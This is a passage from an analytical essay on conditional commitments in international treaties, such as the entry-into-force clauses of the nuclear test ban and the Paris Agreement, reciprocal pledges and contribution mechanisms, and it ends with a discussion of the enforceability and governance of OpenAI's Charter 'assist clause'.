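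But cost can't explain the exact timing. Donald Trump, a candidate in the November 2016 US election, had said he would abandon the agreement. No party could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and the notice took another year to have effect. Governments that wanted to hold the US to the agreement therefore had a reason to bring it into force before the election. The EU also wanted to take part as a full member in the first meeting of the parties that November.

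The agreement entered into force on 4 November, four days before the election. The United States left exactly four years later, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force after both withdrawals. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number required for it to enter into force, unless its text provides for this.

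An ordinary entry-into-force clause differs in a serious way from the models because it protects a state only until the threshold is met. If important rivals leave later, the state must carry on or withdraw as well. In the three-stage model by Carraro and colleagues, by contrast, the minimum keeps signatories in the treaty, because one departure would release the rest. Drafters can include a lasting minimum, as in the Genocide Convention of 1948, which lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen parties. None of the five treaties in the table has such a rule.

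### Forty-four vetoes over the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 specified states have all ratified it. According to *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 35 have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

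The negotiators knew of this danger. The Acronym Institute's detailed history, *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), describes how Britain, China and Russia, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that the treaty bind all eight states then thought able to test: the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India, Israel and Pakistan. Otherwise, any of the eight that joined would have given up tests that a rival outside the treaty could still carry out.

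Other governments proposed clauses that were easier to satisfy. India and Australia were among those that favoured a simple number, like the 65 ratifications that the Chemical Weapons Convention required. The United States preferred any 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers. Iran suggested 65 out of a list of 68, without specifying which three could stay out, and some delegates replied that those three could well be the nuclear ones.

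Britain suggested a formula that would have covered only the eight. According to the Acronym Institute, India, China and Israel objected to being singled out. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would produce a longer list including the eight. Their first version listed the countries due to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories, and India responded by withdrawing its facilities. The final version lists members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, which made it harder for India to remove itself.

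The disguise gave a veto to 36 states beyond the eight that the clause was meant to bind. Of the nine states that have not ratified, six are among the original eight, and the other three are Egypt, Iran and North Korea. Even if each of the 44 states had independently been 98% likely to ratify, the chance of all of them ratifying would have been only 41%, compared with 85% for eight states.

India had warned that it would not accept this pressure. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, indicated that India would stay out without blocking the others, provided that the treaty did not depend on its ratification. When the list stayed in, India vetoed the text at the negotiating conference. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Ghose then said that with this article the treaty would "never enter into force".

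India would probably have refused even without the clause, though the clause may have hardened its refusal. India also demanded a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers would not give, and it tested nuclear weapons less than two years later.

The treaty has no procedure for bypassing a state that refuses to ratify. If it is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified can hold conferences to encourage the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV* explains that these conferences cannot waive the requirement, and several delegates in 1996 dismissed the idea as a "handwringing conference". Governments have held these conferences since 1999. In the latest declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regret the lack of progress among the remaining states "for many years". Indonesia, in 2012, was the most recent of the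 44 required states to ratify.

One state's refusal to ratify has also encouraged others to do the same. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification in 1999. Observer Research Foundation's *CTBT remains an elusive goal* calls that vote the primary reason for other countries, notably China, to hold back. As long as the Senate refuses, ratifying would take political effort in China without bringing the treaty into force. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The clause protected Russia as intended, because Russia could revoke its ratification without breaking a treaty in force.

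### Testing restraint without a treaty in force

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that 188 states had signed the test ban and 179 had ratified it by September 2026. States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty opened for signature. Since then, only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (six times between 2006 and 2017) have openly tested. The United States has not tested since 1992, and France and China carried out their last acknowledged tests in 1996.

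The three states that tested are the same three on the list that never signed. Under the Vienna Convention, signing a treaty obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But states that planned to test had good reason not to sign, so the pattern is weak evidence that signing held anyone back.

The older nuclear powers gave up less than it seemed by not testing. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), the test-ban treaty left them free to use computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They also had data from hundreds of past tests, which a newer nuclear state lacked. A new American test would have given other states an excuse to catch up.

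Reciprocity may matter more in preventing nuclear tests than the treaty, which is not yet in force. When Putin revoked Russia's ratification, he said that Russia would not resume testing unless the United States did so first. In October 2025, President Trump said that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. His energy secretary soon denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and by late September 2026 none had taken place. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that a return to testing could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race". Each nuclear power can thus expect the others to test if it does. Such an arrangement is much easier to sustain among nine nuclear-armed states than among 188 signatories.

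The treaty's organisation also operates even though the entry-into-force clause has not been met. Member states spend about $140 million a year on it, and its network of monitoring stations is, according to the Peace and Health Blog, 90% complete. The network detected all six North Korean tests. Negotiators had designed it to verify a treaty in force, but signatories agreed to build and run it provisionally. This may be the most useful thing they did, because states can reciprocate each other's restraint only if they can observe it.

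On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) can't begin until the treaty enters into force. Their absence became important in 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available seismic data are inconclusive and that very small explosions could escape detection. Inspectors might have settled the question, but without them the unresolved accusation has become an argument for resuming tests.

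### What an easier clause would have changed

The High Seas Treaty took the opposite approach, requiring any sixty ratifications to enter into force. No government could demand concessions for ratifying, because another country's ratification would count just as much. The treaty allows its parties to set up protected areas in waters outside any country's jurisdiction and requires them to assess the environmental effects of new activities there. Morocco's ratification was the sixtieth, almost exactly two years after the treaty opened for signature, and the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026.

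For the same reason, the clause did not guarantee which states would take part. The United States, China and Russia were not among the first sixty. A protected area does not bind the ships of a state outside the treaty, so sixty parties could close a fishing ground to themselves and leave it open to the largest fleets. That risk is tolerable for a treaty whose early duties are mostly to plan and consult, but it would be much less tolerable for one that required military restraint.

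A weighted share avoids both extremes only if its level is well chosen. If Kyoto had required 40% instead of 55%, Poland's ratification in December 2002 would have met the condition. The protocol would have entered into force almost two years sooner, and Russia would have had no veto to bargain with. The higher threshold protected Europe, Japan and Canada from taking on limits without Russia, but they would have lost little by going ahead, since Russia had no cuts to make.

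On 20 June 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the test-ban negotiations, proposed a compromise. The treaty would enter into force once every state on a list had ratified it. If they had not all done so within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless one of the ratifying states asked for a conference. Two-thirds of the ratifying states could then bring the treaty into force, and any that disagreed could postpone their own membership. The Acronym Institute judged the plan ingenious and potentially workable, but too late and too complicated. Russia and Britain rejected it immediately.

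More than 75 states had ratified by the end of 2001, so under Ramaker's plan the treaty could have taken effect in 2002. Britain and France would probably have been members. Russia had ratified too, but might well have postponed its membership because it insisted that the treaty bind all eight states. The United States, China, India, Israel and Pakistan would have been outside the treaty, and inspectors would still have had no right to visit China's test site at Lop Nur.

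An easier clause would therefore have brought the test ban into force without much more restraint from the states that could test. A treaty in force might have drawn some of them in later, as the Montreal Protocol did, but that protocol had a fund to help countries that joined and limits on trade with those that didn't. The test ban has neither, and a nuclear-armed state that stays out still benefits when its rivals do not test.

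## Promises triggered by what others do

A trigger is the event that turns a conditional promise into a duty to act. In the treaties above, the trigger was a set of ratifications, and a government can ratify a treaty and keep polluting or testing. Other promises depend on conduct. Putin's promise not to be the first to resume nuclear tests, for example, depended on whether the United States tested, not on what either country had signed.

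### Three actors in a circle

Suppose that three actors are racing, and each would stop if the other two did. Each of them promises, "I stop once both others have stopped." Because each is waiting for the other two, none of them ever stops, even though they have all kept their promises.

Now suppose that each promises, "I will stop once both others have signed this same promise." An actor can sign before stopping, so the conditions are no longer circular. Once all three have signed, every condition is met and all three must stop.

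The words "this same promise" are essential. If the first actor had agreed to stop once the others signed any pledge, the others could have signed the earlier version, and the first actor would have had to stop while the other two went on waiting for each other. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, compare such commitments to a game in which players submit computer programs whose actions can depend on the other programs.

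If three actors each promise to stop once all the others have stopped, one volunteer isn't enough to trigger the promises, because the other two still wait for each other. In a group of n, the promise binds only the last actor, and only after the other n − 1 have stopped voluntarily. A group of two therefore needs one volunteer, and a group of ten needs nine.

The actors could stagger their conditions instead. One stops first, another promises to stop after one has, a third after two have, and so on. But somebody still has to go first, which brings back the volunteer's dilemma. The chain also breaks easily. If ten actors do this and the second decides to wait for two others instead of one, only the first stops.

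Few people seem willing to cooperate before others do. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent and unconditional cooperation was very rare. Li and Noussair found a similar share of conditional cooperators in groups of different sizes. Members of larger groups may therefore be just as willing to reciprocate, but a promise to stop only after everyone else has stopped requires many more people to act first in a larger group.

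A smaller first step is less risky. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) had players commit money to a common fund little by little, on the theory that this would keep anyone from giving much more than the rest. Rivals could likewise slow down by a tenth at a time, but this wouldn't work for a test ban, which can't be carried out in parts.

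### Everyone or no one

If three actors each promise, "I stop once both others have stopped," their promises are consistent with all three stopping and with none stopping. The same is true whenever each member of a group promises to act once all the others have, but not before. Something other than the wording must determine which outcome occurs.

The effect of a promise to hold back as long as others do may depend on whether the actors are already racing. If they are, the promise changes nothing, but if they have stopped, it can keep them from starting again, because each knows that its own return to racing would free the others from their promises. Putin's statement was of this second kind. Promises triggered by others' conduct are therefore better at preserving restraint than at starting it.

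The outcome can also depend on the method used to work out what the promises require. One method starts by assuming that nobody acts, then repeatedly adds anyone whose condition is met. With the three actors, it adds nobody. The other method starts by assuming that everyone acts, then repeatedly removes anyone whose condition fails, and it ends with all three stopping. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) proves that a largest consistent outcome always exists if no player offers less when others do more.

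The same paper reconstructs a longer circle from the 1978 summit of seven leading economies in Bonn. The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would do so if Germany stimulated growth, and Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs. Britain would act if Japan adopted growth measures, Japan if Canada did the same, and Canada if the United States cut oil imports. Some of these offers had additional conditions, which the United States and Japan met unconditionally. Starting from inaction would have produced no deal, but looking for the largest consistent set of offers would have produced the whole package the leaders agreed to.

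### A rule that selects the higher outcome

Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler turned the second method into a formal procedure, the conditional contribution mechanism. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a version in which each player sends a message of the form "I am willing to contribute if at least k of us contribute in total." With five players, choosing k = 1 means "always" and k = 6 means "never". A computer then finds the largest number K such that at least K players named K or less, and those players contribute.

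For example, suppose the five players send 3, 3, 3, 5 and 6 as the minimum number of contributors they require. The last player will not contribute, because there are only five players. The fourth will not contribute either, because that player requires all five to do so. The first three require only three contributors, so they contribute. The organiser of an assurance contract fixes the threshold in advance, but here the players set it through their own messages and can change it in the next round.

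The mechanism removes the circularity, but it can't make anyone offer to contribute. If all five players send "never", none can gain by changing their message alone, so failure remains an equilibrium in a single round. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on repetition. Reischmann and Oechssler assume that players change their messages only in ways that don't immediately make them worse off, and that they avoid messages others could exploit. For instance, if four players are contributing, each should insist on four contributors. If they all lowered their demand to three, one could drop out while the other three still had to contribute.

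Under these assumptions, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for some players and worse for none. This limits how many states can stay outside in the example of ten states, where restraint costs a state 2.5 and gives every state 1, and only three sign if there is no participation clause. If three states were outside under the mechanism, each could safely offer to hold back if all ten did. If all three made the offer, each would gain 3 and lose 2.5, so at most two states can stay outside permanently. With a hundred states the limit is still two, so at least 98 would hold back.

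In theory, the mechanism almost eliminates the group-size effect. But it does so by making every contributor pivotal, and the players in the model do not look far ahead. As with a unanimity clause, a state that looked further ahead might drop out and expect the others to settle for a lower number in the next round.

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes the experiment, in which 195 participants played in fixed groups of five for twenty rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them all into a common fund, and each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group. Each player earned 30 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did, but any player could gain 4 by withholding if the others' contributions stayed the same. Some groups used the conditional mechanism, while in others players just chose whether to contribute.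 In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of being someone who gained nothing from the fund, and players knew only their own type.

| Average contribution rate, last ten rounds | Conditional mechanism | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew all the payoffs | 93% | 60% |
| Players knew only their own type | 81% | 53% |

The second row counts only players who benefited from the fund. When payoffs were known, contributions began at similar levels under both rules, then declined where players had a simple choice. In the last four rounds with known payoffs, every group using the mechanism had four or five contributors. But when players did not know each other's types, some tried to free-ride near the end and reduced their groups' contributions to zero.

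Players behaved only partly as the theory assumes. More than nine in ten of their messages avoided an immediate loss, but only about half were also safe from exploitation. Even so, 14 of the 20 groups using the mechanism settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the mechanism to let players choose how much to give. Each player sends two messages of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if the total is y units." Suppose three players are each giving 4 units on condition that the total is 12, and one wants all three to give 10. Having two messages lets that player add the new offer while keeping the existing one. With only one message, the player would have to withdraw the existing offer, and the agreement would collapse if the others didn't follow.

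With the mechanism, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players knew each other's payoffs, and contributions were higher than with simple voluntary giving. When players did not know each other's payoffs, contributions were still fairly high, but voluntary giving did just as well. Rival states and companies usually don't know each other's payoffs, so this result weakens the case for using the mechanism among them.

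The evidence on larger groups conflicts. Oechssler's preliminary paper *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (2026) cites an experiment by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni in which the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied whether groups would set up institutions such as sanctions or enforced commitments, and found that they almost never succeeded when group size rose from four to eight or twelve. The results may differ because those groups first had to create the institution, whereas experimenters supplied the conditional mechanism.

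### Conditions in national law

Governments have no central system with the power to decide which of their conditional pledges take effect, so Heitzig and colleagues propose that parliaments pass laws that refer to each other. In their example, country A offers to cut emissions by one tonne for every two tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total is at least 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D passed no law, the other three could reach at most 26 billion, so none of them would have to cut anything.

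Some American states have made a promise of this kind through the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member has passed a law promising its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of all electors have joined. No state has to change how it awards electors before the others do. The compact had not reached its threshold by the 2024 election.

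Heitzig and colleagues found that very few national climate pledges under the Paris Agreement included conditions, and that most of those conditions were too vague, or too different from one another, to have much effect.

### Europe's offer of 30%

The European Union made the best-known offer of this kind. In March 2007 its heads of government promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. They also promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

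The EU never decided that others had met these conditions. After the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the United States offered to cut emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level, which was only about 4% below their 1990 level. The Senate never passed the bill meant to deliver that cut. Japan and Australia each offered cuts of up to 25%, but only as part of an ambitious agreement that included the other major economies. Each of these offers depended on what others did, and there was no procedure for finding the largest set of offers whose conditions could all be met together.

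The reward was also small, since the extra ten points amounted to a little over half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of world emissions. If "comparable" meant the same 30%, the United States would have had to cut roughly 1.6 billion tonnes more than it had offered. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) examines whether such an offer could get the other large emitters to act, considering both its effect on their costs and the domestic politics of making it.

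Domestic politics mattered in Europe. The European Commission estimated in 2010 that the recession had reduced the annual cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion. Environment ministers from Britain, France and Germany called for 30% regardless of what others did, while Poland led the opposition. Since nobody had defined "comparable" or appointed a judge, these same governments had to agree on whether the condition had been met. A more precise condition would have settled the question, but given the American offer, it probably would not have been met.

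In 2012 the EU repeated the offer in a footnote to the Doha Amendment. Its emissions in 2020 were roughly 30% below the 1990 level anyway, with help from cheaper renewable energy and the pandemic. An unconditional promise may do more to win over foreign voters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges raised support abroad.

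### Promises that lapse

A trigger can also end a duty. *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)* (Baker, 2009) describes the two conferences that produced the Hague Conventions on the laws of war, the first of which followed an invitation from Tsar Nicholas II in 1898. The 1907 convention on land warfare applied only between its parties, and "then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". This general participation clause meant that a state did not have to obey rules that one of its enemies had never accepted. But it also meant that a single belligerent outside the convention released all the others from it, even if that belligerent followed the rules.

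Britain and the United States ratified the 1907 convention in November 1909, but Uruguay and Venezuela signed without ever ratifying, according to Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* (1907). Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified it either, so when the First World War began with an Austrian attack on Serbia, the convention did not formally apply, even between Germany and France, which had both ratified it. The belligerents still accused each other of violating its rules, which were much the same as those in an 1899 convention that Serbia and Montenegro had ratified.

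Defendants at Nuremberg invoked the clause because several belligerents in the Second World War had again been outside the convention. The tribunal declined to decide whether the clause applied. It held that by 1939 civilised nations generally recognised the convention's rules as customary law, which bound Germany whether or not the clause applied. The Geneva Conventions of 1929 and 1949 abandoned the clause, so their parties remain bound to each other even if another belligerent has not joined.

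The London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave its parties a more limited release. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. Under Article 21, the "escalator clause", a party could exceed its limit if its security was "in the opinion of that Party materially affected by new construction" by an outside power. It first had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

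In 1936 Britain invoked the escalator clause to exceed its 150,000-ton destroyer limit by keeping about 40,000 tons of old ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States and Japan then claimed increases of their own. Nobody treated the British decision as the end of the treaty, which expired on schedule that December. Japan's refusal to accept new limits did far more damage to naval arms control than the clause did.

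The clause left the judgement to the party that wanted to build, just as some AI developers' promises about their competitors leave it to the developer. But that party had to state its reasons and the size of its increase, and it knew the others could respond in proportion.

A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, showed how hard it can be to observe a trigger. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan did not, and the limit rose. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them to avoid delay. The treaty had no such automatic rule for the size of ships, and the naval-history website Navy General Board notes that this limit rose only after further diplomacy. Japan had refused to say what it was building, and when the other parties raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons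 in 1938, it was secretly building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

### One breach among many

Once a promise binds, a larger group has more members who might break it. Suppose each party independently has a 5% chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 14% with three parties and 40% with ten. If the first breach releases everybody, this is also the chance that the agreement collapses. The table compares this rule with rules that tolerate one or two breaches.

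| Breaches needed to release everyone | 3 parties | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| Two | 0.7% | 9% | 96% |
| Three | 0.01% | 1% | 88% |

A fixed allowance for cheating does little to protect an agreement among a very large group, but one that grows with the group works much better. If the agreement ends only when more than a tenth of the parties have cheated, the chance of collapse is 9% with ten parties and about 1% with a hundred.

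The calculation assumes that parties are equally likely to cheat under every rule, but a harsh rule should deter some of them. In the ten-state example, a state that cheats gains 1.5 if the others keep complying and loses 7.5 if they all stop. But to make a ten-party agreement as durable as one that tolerates a single breach, the harsh rule would have to reduce each party's chance of cheating from 5% to about 0.9%. It might deter enough deliberate cheating to do this, but it can't deter accidents or false accusations, which are a particular danger where monitoring is poor, as it still is for AI training.

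A graded response can deter cheating while preserving more of the benefits of restraint. Each state that resumes the harmful activity reduces the cheater's payoff by 1, so if two of the other nine do so, the cheater loses 2 and no longer gains by cheating. The seven that continue to hold back still gain 4.5 each, instead of nothing. Two are also enough in a group of a hundred. Choosing them is difficult, though, because the states that resume do better than those that don't. If states can hold back partially, all nine could instead relax their restraint by a little over a fifth. Heitzig and colleagues similarly suggest that commitments that adjust smoothly to what others do could deter cheating better than ones that change in sharp steps.

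States have also made pledges that release only the victims of a violation. When Britain and France joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons, they reserved the right to stop observing it towards any enemy that violated it. A breach in one war would not free them to use gas in another. The European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation might have deterred them even without a treaty. Italy had used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas.

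International law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Disarmament is the usual example. A state may not suspend treaty provisions that protect people in a humanitarian emergency or a war, even if another state has broken them.

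Graded responses work better for pollution than for activities in which one unrestrained actor could cause a disaster. Two more polluters make a shared problem slightly worse, but two more actors resuming such a dangerous activity would multiply the risk. The other parties would need a penalty that doesn't involve resuming the activity themselves, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade.

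## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project

Unlike the promises described so far, which depend on what others have signed, given up or resumed, the one OpenAI made in April 2018 depends on how close a rival is to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In its Charter, a single page of principles, it worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise is often called the assist clause.

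### Who qualifies, how close, and who decides

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", though it could have tied them to something outsiders can check, such as published safety tests or independent audits. The omission matters because OpenAI's founders started out with views about who should not develop AI first. In 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025 by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes former OpenAI employees, reproduces the message.

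OpenAI gave only an example of how close to AGI the other project must be, writing that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is harder to verify than a count of ratifications because the probability is a matter of judgement, and forecasters often disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive.

The example also works badly in a crowded race, because it concerns the chances of a single project. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and with ten such developers it is 89%, yet each developer remains well below the 50% trigger. If several rivals passed 50%, OpenAI would have no rule for choosing which to assist. If OpenAI were equally close to AGI, it could also argue that no rival was about to build it "before we do".

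The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the assist clause's condition has been met, so the decision falls to OpenAI. The company accepted much tighter terms when money depended on the definition of AGI. Its partnership with Microsoft long included a provision that ended Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), a 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI. OpenAI has never added a numerical threshold or an independent panel to the assist clause.

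The charter left everything else to "case-by-case agreements", which would have to settle how many staff and chips OpenAI handed over, what it got in return, and whether it could compete again if the other project became careless. Either side could therefore stall the arrangement by rejecting the other's terms, even after both agreed that the trigger had been met.

### Yielding to a leader

An assurance contract commits its signers to hold back together. The assist clause requires no restraint from the rival, which may go faster with OpenAI's help, and no promise from anyone else. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to give way to a reckless project, but OpenAI could still be the only one of n developers to stop competing, leaving the other n − 1 in the race.

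How much OpenAI's promise helps depends on how far behind the leader each developer is. Suppose a careful leader is three months ahead of OpenAI, four months ahead of a third developer and nine months ahead of a fourth. The leader can use those three months for extra safety work before anyone catches up. If OpenAI stops, the margin grows by one month, to four. If the third developer also makes and keeps the same promise, it grows by another five, to nine. If OpenAI were in third place, its stopping alone would not lengthen the margin. These gaps roughly match Amodei's estimates of the gaps between real developers.

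The case for the clause is stronger if every developer adopts it. Players in n-person chicken struggle to settle who should yield, but the clause settles this in advance by having whoever is behind yield to a safe leader. If all developers followed that rule and agreed on who was ahead, all but one would stop, however many there were. They also wouldn't get stuck waiting for one another, because the trigger is the leader's position, not another developer's restraint.

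OpenAI might also lose less by yielding than an ordinary company would. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. The open letter cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the goal is not for OpenAI to be the one that builds it. An organisation that really held this view would lose money and prestige by stopping but would still get what it most wanted.

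Pooling staff and chips could let the leader do more safety work without slowing down. It could also let the leader reach AGI sooner and skip that work, because the clause doesn't oblige the leader to use its larger lead for safety. OpenAI would have to negotiate that obligation in the case-by-case agreement, while it still had something to offer.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI promised to stop competing near the end of the race, but gave itself a reason to compete hard until then. A strong competitor that drops out late may have sped up the race more than its departure slows it.

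### Everyone's own safe project

Even if every developer adopted the clause, each one behind the leader would have to accept the leader as safe before yielding. Suppose each does so with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. All of them would then yield 41% of the time if there were four developers behind the leader, and 13% of the time if there were nine. Larger groups are again less likely to have everyone comply, here because developers may disagree about who deserves to win.

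Such disagreement is common among AI developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, now runs a competing developer and took OpenAI to court. The central question in that trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), was whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. People who start a company because they distrust the existing ones are unlikely to decide later that one of those companies should build AGI. A developer can believe in the clause, apply it honestly and still never find a rival that qualifies.

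Competition law is a further obstacle. EU law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. A promise that OpenAI made entirely on its own would fall outside the ban, but if rivals published matching promises, regulators could treat the exchange as an understanding not to compete. The breach would date from that understanding, even if no leader ever triggered a clause. It is therefore safest for OpenAI not to ask its rivals to adopt the clause, although the clause achieves far more when rivals adopt it.

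Carrying out the promise is riskier still. Regulators are most likely to object to joint research when both partners could have built the product alone, were close to doing so, and face few other serious competitors. The assist clause takes effect at that stage. The EU exempts some joint research, but when rivals work together to improve existing products, their combined market share can't exceed 25%. OpenAI would run less legal risk if it slowed down or moved its researchers to safety work without consulting the leader, but it would then be stopping without assisting.

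*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the leading companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. The complaint rests on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

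Investors would bear much of the cost of keeping the promise. OpenAI had no shareholders when it wrote the Charter, but it has since raised enormous sums. In October 2025 the nonprofit's 26% stake in the business was worth about $130 billion, so other shareholders held about $370 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would lose much of that value unless the leading project gave it a stake in return. The nonprofit would lose too, since it holds both its stake and a warrant for more shares that pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

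### What the restructuring did to the clause

Investors in OpenAI's old for-profit company had clear warning that its duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles came before "any obligation to generate a profit". The warning was in the company's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quoted in a letter of May 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace that company with a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer have control, and the proposal did not mention the Charter.

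OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, before its recapitalization went ahead, and they made the Charter one of their conditions. Under the Delaware terms, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. An attorney at the department called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

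In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A San Francisco court hears disputes under the agreement, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Taking down the Charter page would look like a clear breach. Refusing to assist a rival would be much less clearly a breach, because a court would first have to decide whether the rival was safe and close to AGI, without a definition of either.

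Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the outcome as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But it added that the commitment would legally bind the new company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done. It also asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have published this.

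Under the certificate, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule could matter more than the Charter. If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, directors would have to ignore investors' losses. They could still find that no rival qualified, or that competing served the mission better.

Much therefore depends on who the directors are. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, but the agreement does not make it responsible for judging rivals. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The review also cites court filings in Musk's case showing that Altman, who sits on both boards, held stakes worth more than $2 billion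 in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Some of those companies would probably lose sales if OpenAI stopped competing.

The trial has little other bearing on the assist clause, because the case centered on other promises. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that in closing arguments, Musk's side accused OpenAI's leaders of failing to share its technology openly or put safety first, as its "founding charter" required. The Charter that contains the assist clause is a later document, published in 2018, three years after OpenAI was founded. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but its verdict leaves open whether anyone could enforce the clause.

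### New principles beside the old page

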